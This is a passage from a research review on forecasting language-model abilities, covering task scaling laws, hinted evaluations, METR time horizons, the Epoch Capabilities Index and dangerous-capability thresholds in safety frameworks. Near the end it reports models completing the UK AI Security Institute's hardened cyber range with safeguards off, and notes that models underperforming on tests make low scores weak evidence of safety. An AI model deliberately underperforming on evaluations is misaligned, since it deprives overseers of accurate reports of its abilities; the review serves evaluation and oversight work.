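In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had used smaller models to forecast GPT-4's success rate on some coding problems. A common method now is to forecast a model's loss on the right answers to a test and then convert that loss into accuracy. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this on eight tests for two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. To fit the forecasting formulas, they trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the same mixture of data, using less than 1% of the two larger models' combined compute.

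Their task loss, $\ell$, is minus the log-probability of the right answer's text, divided by its length in bytes. For MMLU, the two fitted formulas are

$$\ell(N,D) = \frac{38.07}{N^{0.23}} + \frac{100.09}{D^{0.24}} + 0.45, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{0.74}{1+e^{-4.83(\ell-0.62)}}.$$

The first formula has the same form as the one Hoffmann's group fitted to the loss on ordinary text. The second is an S-shaped curve. When the loss is high, accuracy is about 26%, close to chance, and it approaches 100% as the loss falls. The table shows the results of both formulas for the smallest and largest of the 16 models and for the 7-billion-parameter target.

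| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 3.8 billion | 0.47 | 0.50 | 1.43 | 27% |
| 1.3 billion | 256 billion | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 39% |
| 6.9 billion | 3.95 trillion | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 52% |

The target scored about 49%. Most of the error in the table comes from rounding in the published constants, since a change of 0.005 in the first exponent shifts the last figure by about two points. With the unrounded constants, Bhagia and colleagues missed the target's score by 0.6 points and the 13-billion-parameter model's score by 0.3 points.

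The forecasts were also within about two points on three other tests, including HellaSwag, but on ARC-Challenge they were more than 10 points too low for both models, mainly because the first formula overestimated the loss. The average error over all eight tests was about four points. Tests on which a small model's loss fluctuated more between neighbouring checkpoints tended to have larger errors in the second step, so a developer can get some warning that a forecast may be unreliable before training the large model.

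Bhagia and colleagues also tried a task loss that includes the wrong options, which might seem sensible given the analysis of ARC-Challenge. It made the second step more accurate on average, but the full forecasts for MMLU were then off by 9 and 10 points. This loss varies so little that small errors in forecasting it become large errors in forecasting accuracy. On PIQA, for example, a fall in the loss from 0.69 to 0.65 corresponds to a rise in accuracy from chance to 83%. The simpler loss ignores the wrong options but still gave a good forecast over MMLU's 14,042 questions. So the score on a whole test can be predictable even when many of the individual answers aren't.

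All these forecasts are for tests scored on the text of the answers. When the models had to choose a letter instead, the small ones scored at chance, so their scores showed no trend to extrapolate. Accuracy rose rapidly on every test after about 290 billion tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model, and after about 170 billion in the larger one. That it rose on all the tests at the same time is further evidence that models learn to answer with letters as one general skill. To forecast the final MMLU scores in this format, Bhagia and colleagues needed checkpoints from the target models themselves, up to about the halfway point of training for one model and the quarter point for the other. Their forecasts were then within half a point, but much of the training budget had already been spent.

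Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues object that errors accumulate over two steps. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they predict accuracy directly from compute $C$, with minus its logarithm following a power law:

$$-\ln(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{a}{C^{\,b}}.$$

Krajewski's group reports that its one-step formula extrapolates better than the two-step method. Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite for their own one-step formula, but that formula had seven constants to fit from 16 models, which were trained on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The formula from Krajewski's group is simpler, and the group claims it only for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, so a developer who changes that ratio would need a new fit.

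### How often is there a trend to extend?

Successful forecasts mostly concern a few tests whose scores follow a regular trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tests from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them (39%), scores closely followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. As the loss improved, scores on the other 28 fell, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

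Small differences in the experiment could change the pattern. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre's results with those of another study that used several of the same tests and training datasets. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean trend in the second study but changed direction as the loss fell in Gadre's. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. Scores on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in Gadre's study.

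The BoolQ trend did not show up in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some irregular results may therefore reflect the choice of models more than the ability. The 39% comes from one collection of tests, and S-shaped rises were classed as irregular even though two-step forecasts are designed for them, so it is not an estimate of how many abilities are predictable in general. But it does mean that developers have to check each test for a trend, in their own setup, before relying on one.

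### When equal loss means equal ability

Two models pretrained on the same data to the same loss usually have about the same abilities. Lourie and colleagues (2026) credit this finding to *LLMs on the Line* and report that it holds across changes in model size, training settings, architecture and even tokenizer. A developer comparing two architectures on the same data can therefore often choose between them by loss alone. There are exceptions, such as the fluctuations in OLMo3-32B while its loss looked stable. The rule also can't be used to forecast what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has yet reached.

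Comparing models by their loss can fail when they were pretrained on different data. Gadre's group trained models on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on C4, models trained on either collection had about the same HellaSwag score at the same loss. When they measured loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 scored much higher at the same loss, probably because C4 contains little code, which makes these models worse at predicting code but not at everyday English. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training data looked better.

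This dependence on data could make Marin's forecasts of test scores less accurate. Marin's small models scored near chance, so it fitted the conversion from probability to accuracy on other developers' models, which were trained on different data. That conversion may not hold exactly for Marin's own models.

Another approach allows for the differences between developers by forecasting the best score any of them is likely to reach with a given amount of compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026, including models with post-training. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the upper edge of the scores rather than the average. They fitted the curves on earlier generations of models and tested them on later ones, because better data or post-training could raise the scores possible with the same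 compute. The curves can help with planning, but they don't predict a particular model's score.

### Extrapolating from scores and solutions

If no single formula fits every test, a program could learn the typical shapes of score curves from past training runs. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to do this, using data from 144 public pretraining runs, each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks. The network forecasts a model's later scores from its scores so far, the compute used between them, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of real text.

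Hu and colleagues gave the network the first fifth of each new run and had it predict scores for the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped law, even though the law had the advantage of using the model's true future loss. The table shows the average error on two of the tests, in percentage points.

| Method | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
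| Always predicting the average score from the training data | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| S-shaped law with the true future loss | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Neural network with past scores only | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Neural network with past scores and token probabilities | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the run's own earlier scores, which the S-shaped law doesn't use. On MMLU, that law was hardly better than always predicting the average. The network's uncertainty estimates were also realistic, with 77.6% of results falling inside ranges meant to contain 80%. The network worked on model families and tasks it hadn't been trained on, including a model that isn't a pure Transformer. But it can make a forecast only once training is under way, and it learned from runs of models with at most 1 billion parameters, which offer few examples of abilities that appear only in much larger models.

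A model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognise parts of a good solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) make use of this in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They give a model a solution written by an expert, which can be a person or a stronger model, and measure how well it predicts each token. One measure is whether the expert's token is the model's first choice. If $m_t$ is the result at token $t$ and $w_t$ is the weight given to that token, the score for the solution is

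$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, m_t}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

The weights matter because most tokens in a solution are easy. Suppose two models both correctly predict the 90 easy tokens in a 100-token solution, but one gets 2 of the 10 hard tokens right and the other gets 6. With equal weights, they score 92% and 96%. If each hard token has a weight of 0.8 and each easy one 0.1, they score 62% and 81%.

Patel and colleagues combined ten measures with eight kinds of weighting and trained a simple program to rank models from the resulting 80 scores. They tested it on 18 models from six families, using difficult reasoning benchmarks that had not been used to fit the program. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' real rankings, compared with 0.36 for rankings by loss on general web text. The best single measure reached 0.54, so combining several measures accounts for much of the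 program's success.

Forecasting an unfinished model's score is harder than ranking finished models. In a separate experiment, Patel and colleagues extrapolated these measures from early checkpoints to later checkpoints trained with up to 18 times the compute. They predicted accuracy with about half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute.

### Making the test easier

The hardest case to forecast is a test on which every available model scores at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) approached it by fine-tuning small models on the task. The fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt. This threshold rose with the number of fine-tuning examples. Snell and colleagues fitted a curve to the shift and extended it back to the few examples in an ordinary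 prompt, to predict the loss at which prompted models would begin to beat chance.

On four tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, the curve predicted to within 0.1 the loss at which prompted models would start to improve. In some cases, the prediction could be made using models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach that point. But an error of 0.1 can be large in practice, because lowering the loss by that much can take far more training text.

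van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) leave the models unchanged and make the test easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, they give models hints of adjustable strength, $H$. Suppose a problem asks how many rolls are left when a baker makes 12 trays of 8 and sells 70. The worked solution is "12 × 8 = 96. 96 − 70 = 26." One kind of hint puts the first part of the solution in the prompt, so a model given "12 × 8 = 96" only has to subtract. (The hint never includes the final answer.) Another kind shows the solution with some of its words hidden at random. For both, $H$ is the fraction of the solution shown.

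The third kind uses a stronger model as a teacher. At each step, the evaluator multiplies the teacher's scores for the possible next tokens by $H$, adds them to the small model's scores, and samples a token from the result. For all three kinds, $H=0$ is the original test.

Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints got stronger, even for models that scored near zero without them. A stronger hint had much the same effect as more training compute. van Adrichem and colleagues therefore fitted one formula to both:

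$$\text{accuracy}(C,H) = \max\!\big(F,\; B + (A-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $C$ is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. $A$ and $B$ are the upper and lower limits of the S-shaped curve, and $F$ is a floor that lets accuracy stay flat before it starts to rise. The table shows an invented case with $F=B=0$, $A=1$, $\beta_1=2$, $\beta_2=5$ and $\beta_3=-47$.

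| Training compute | No hint ($H=0$) | Half the solution ($H=0.5$) | Whole solution ($H=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 0.01% | 0.15% | 1.8% |
| $10^{20}$ | 0.09% | 1.1% | 11.9% |
| $10^{21}$ | 0.7% | 7.6% | 50% |
| $10^{23}$ | 26.9% | 81.8% | 98.2% |

Suppose researchers have only the three smaller models, all of which would score close to zero on an ordinary test without hints. When the models are shown the whole solution, the logarithm of their odds of a right answer is −4, −2 and 0, rising by 2 for every tenfold increase in compute. Showing the largest of the three only half the solution lowers its logarithm from 0 to −2.5, so removing the other half should lower it to −5. A hundred times more compute should then add 4, giving −1, or an accuracy of 26.9%.

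Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method on Marin's models, using GSM8K. With a teacher, they fitted the formula to models trained with up to $10^{20}$ operations and forecast the score of one trained with $10^{23}$. The forecast was within 3 points of the larger model's actual score of 25.9%. A standard law fitted to the same smaller models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and fitting it to models trained with up to $10^{22}$ operations still gave a forecast 12 points too low.

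The success came partly from the hints and partly from training extra models with different random seeds and averaging the results. Across nine choices of which models to include in the fit, the average error was 3.3 points with the extra seeds and 10.2 with only the original ones. The kind of hint also mattered. When van Adrichem and colleagues took hints from parts of the solution instead of from a teacher, one kind gave forecasts well below the true score and the other well above it once they extrapolated beyond ten times the compute. Averaging the two was more accurate.

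They also applied that average to families of post-trained models on harder tests, such as competition mathematics. The median error across all the model families and tests in the main comparison was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. This gap probably overstates the usual advantage of hints, because the comparison left out cases in which every model scored above zero. A standard law also has almost no signal to fit when the small models score near zero. One fitted to two Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% for a larger model that scored 12%.

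Of the five model families, only Marin's was built as a scaling series on one data recipe, and it has only one model at $10^{23}$ operations. The formula also assumes that a given hint is worth the same amount of compute at every scale. If a larger model solved problems by a new method that small models couldn't use even with help, a forecast from the small models could be far too low.

The method needs a correct solution to every problem, with reasoning that a model can follow. The version with a teacher also needs a stronger model that uses the same tokenizer. For the post-trained families, van Adrichem and colleagues used the largest model in the fit as the teacher and showed it the solutions, but the forecasts were poor. They expect it to become harder to build tests that the best models haven't already mastered and that have verified solutions. If no person or model can yet solve a problem,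 there is no solution to turn into a hint.

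## How are unforeseen abilities looked for in today's strongest models?

Nobody can write a test in advance for every ability a new model might have. Evaluators therefore give each model a wide range of tasks and combine the results into a single number they can track from one model to the next. Two widely used numbers are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Evaluators also build very hard tests of particular abilities, including dangerous ones such as breaking into a company's network. The combined numbers have risen fairly steadily, while scores on some of the hard tests have gone from nearly zero to nearly perfect in little more than a year.

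### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The first set had 170, mostly in software. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, and many of the longest took eight hours or more.
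2. Time people on them. People who knew the field but not the particular project made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The average time of the successful attempts is the task's length.
3. Have the model attempt the same tasks, with a program scoring each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve to the model's success rate as a function of task length.

The curve can be written as

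$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t = h$, the model succeeds half the time. In the first results, models could do tasks about a fifth as long as $h$ with 80% success, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86. The table uses that value to show what a growing time horizon means for tasks that take a person eight hours.

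| Time horizon (hours) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on eight-hour tasks | 14% | 23% | 36% | 50% | 64% | 77% |

The curve rises gradually because it averages over many tasks. On any one task, a new model may always succeed where the previous model always failed.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of early 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November 2026 that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, which means horizons grow tenfold per year instead of threefold. On METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

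The estimated pace depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and retested 14 models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days.

Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in that set that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were still hard for the model. At the current doubling time, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that the doubling time moved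 by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Longer tasks would help, but timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only over a limited range. GPT-2 would score zero on research mathematics and so would its weaker predecessor, while today's models all get nearly everything right on many older tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale, and the research organisation Epoch AI uses their method for its index. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

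$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for hints, $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is larger when the benchmark's questions are closer together in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores connect their benchmarks. It doesn't use dates or training compute.

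They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best score rose by about 0.55 a year. The published index stretches this scale to larger numbers. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later.

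Steady progress on this scale can look like a jump on a single benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 6, and the best model improves by 0.55 a year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2.10 | 2.65 | 3.20 | 3.75 |
| Score | 0.4% | 11% | 77% | 99% |

This is the threshold mechanism behind many of the jumps in earlier sections, now applied to a whole test.

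The index also summarizes each model with one number, so two models with equal scores can have quite different strengths. When Ho and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores, Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse than predicted on one involving images.

A harder problem is that a point on the index may not represent the same gain in capability at the top of the scale as lower down. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units like those on a thermometer, so none can establish whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI found that the index's best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, but that finding depends on the points being equal. The acceleration may also not be general, since Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning can use automatically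 checked answers.

### Two rapid changes

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version.

Steady progress on the index could explain the rise from 5% to 97.6% only if Tier 4's slope were about ten times WinoGrande's. In the formula, that rise requires $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$ to increase by about 6.7, but fourteen months at 0.55 a year adds only 0.64 to $C_m$. Such a steep slope is possible if Tier 4's problems are all about equally hard for models. Mathematical ability may also have improved faster than the average, and the change of version makes the comparison inexact. Ho and colleagues warned in December 2025 that they were probably overestimating the difficulty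 of the newest benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores give little evidence of where the steep part of the curve begins.

The other change was on a cyber range, a simulated network for testing hacking ability. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute [AISI], 2026) describes the institute's hardest range, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI had spent five months on the range, and its chief executive said they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

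AISI ran the tests with the models' safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The number of runs was also small, and a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in 12 out of 12. Still, chance can't plausibly explain a change from no successes to 23 out of 23.

These headline results count only complete attacks, so they don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol made no progress or nearly finished. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so errors compound as in a long sum scored by exact match. That could explain much of why the jump is so steep, but reliability at each stage must still have improved a great deal between models. Only stage-by-stage results for all three models could show whether that improvement was gradual.

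The time and cost of successful runs showed progress that the success rate did not. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. Results on easier ranges also give some idea of earlier progress. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

### High averages, weak spots

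Averages can also hide things that strong models do badly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. METR's November update had a similar result on tasks that need judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

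In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% success. He calculates that extrapolations from the benchmarks give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's.

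Part of that gap may come from differences in whose working time is measured. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own staff, a task that takes them three hours might take 15 to 54 hours for the kind of newcomer METR uses. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences between tidy test tasks and ordinary work, since Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length.

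### Why loss and training compute are weaker guides

Pretraining loss is a fairly good guide to the abilities of base models trained on the same data, but reinforcement learning has made it a poor guide to those of finished models. The table gives the base model's loss on OpenAI's code and the finished model's score on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). That version uses many internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones above.

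| Model | Pretraining loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3, which had far more reinforcement learning. The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025, with no matching change in trend in the capability indexes, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that using them better raises benchmark scores without changing the loss.

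Training compute has become less informative as well. Jared Kaplan, a co-author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and outside estimates had typically been too high. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes $10^{26}$ operations this year would take about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ next year and $3 \times 10^{24}$ the year after.

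### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Several developers have published safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance and tie precautions to them. One example, given by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. At launch, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability "Critical" under its own framework, and AISI considers its results consistent with that rating.

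Such a framework works only if developers test often enough and act before the dangerous level, not at it. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a developer that tests every six months will find that the time horizon has more than tripled since the last test. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts algorithmic improvements as well as operations, and aimed for a sixfold safety margin. Sixfold yearly gains in efficiency would use up that margin in a year even if the number of operations stayed the same. (Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.)

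A margin is also hard to define on a test where models score zero. Developers could not have predicted from GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Zero Energy that the next model would succeed every time. They can detect progress earlier by using easier ranges, giving credit for completed stages, or providing hints. They also have to account for under-elicitation, which makes low scores weak evidence of safety, and contamination, which can inflate scores.

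The choice of models to test can change how fast progress appears to be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. When unreleased models are included, progress appears to accelerate more steadily, to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The public models alone provide too few data points to tell these patterns apart. Because a company can use its models internally before releasing them, tests before public release can also come too late to catch the risks of that use.

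Some laws use training compute as a trigger instead. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts a model as frontier only above $10^{26}$. A developer can calculate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test, and the result isn't affected by prompts, leaked questions or a model underperforming. But as efficiency improves, a fixed limit misses a growing number of capable models. According to Kaplan, most of this year's Claude models would each fall below California's limit on their own.

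In a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one commenter argues that this is bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Another replies that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded $10^{26}$. Compute is therefore more useful for deciding to start testing a model than for deciding to skip testing. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports tracking a developer's total supply as well as single training runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how companies divide their compute, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents.

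OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed shared limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, and that developers can change the measured loss through training and test format. Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

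Outsiders can't yet check most of these measurements. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the organisation's study of Anthropic that the company seems to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.
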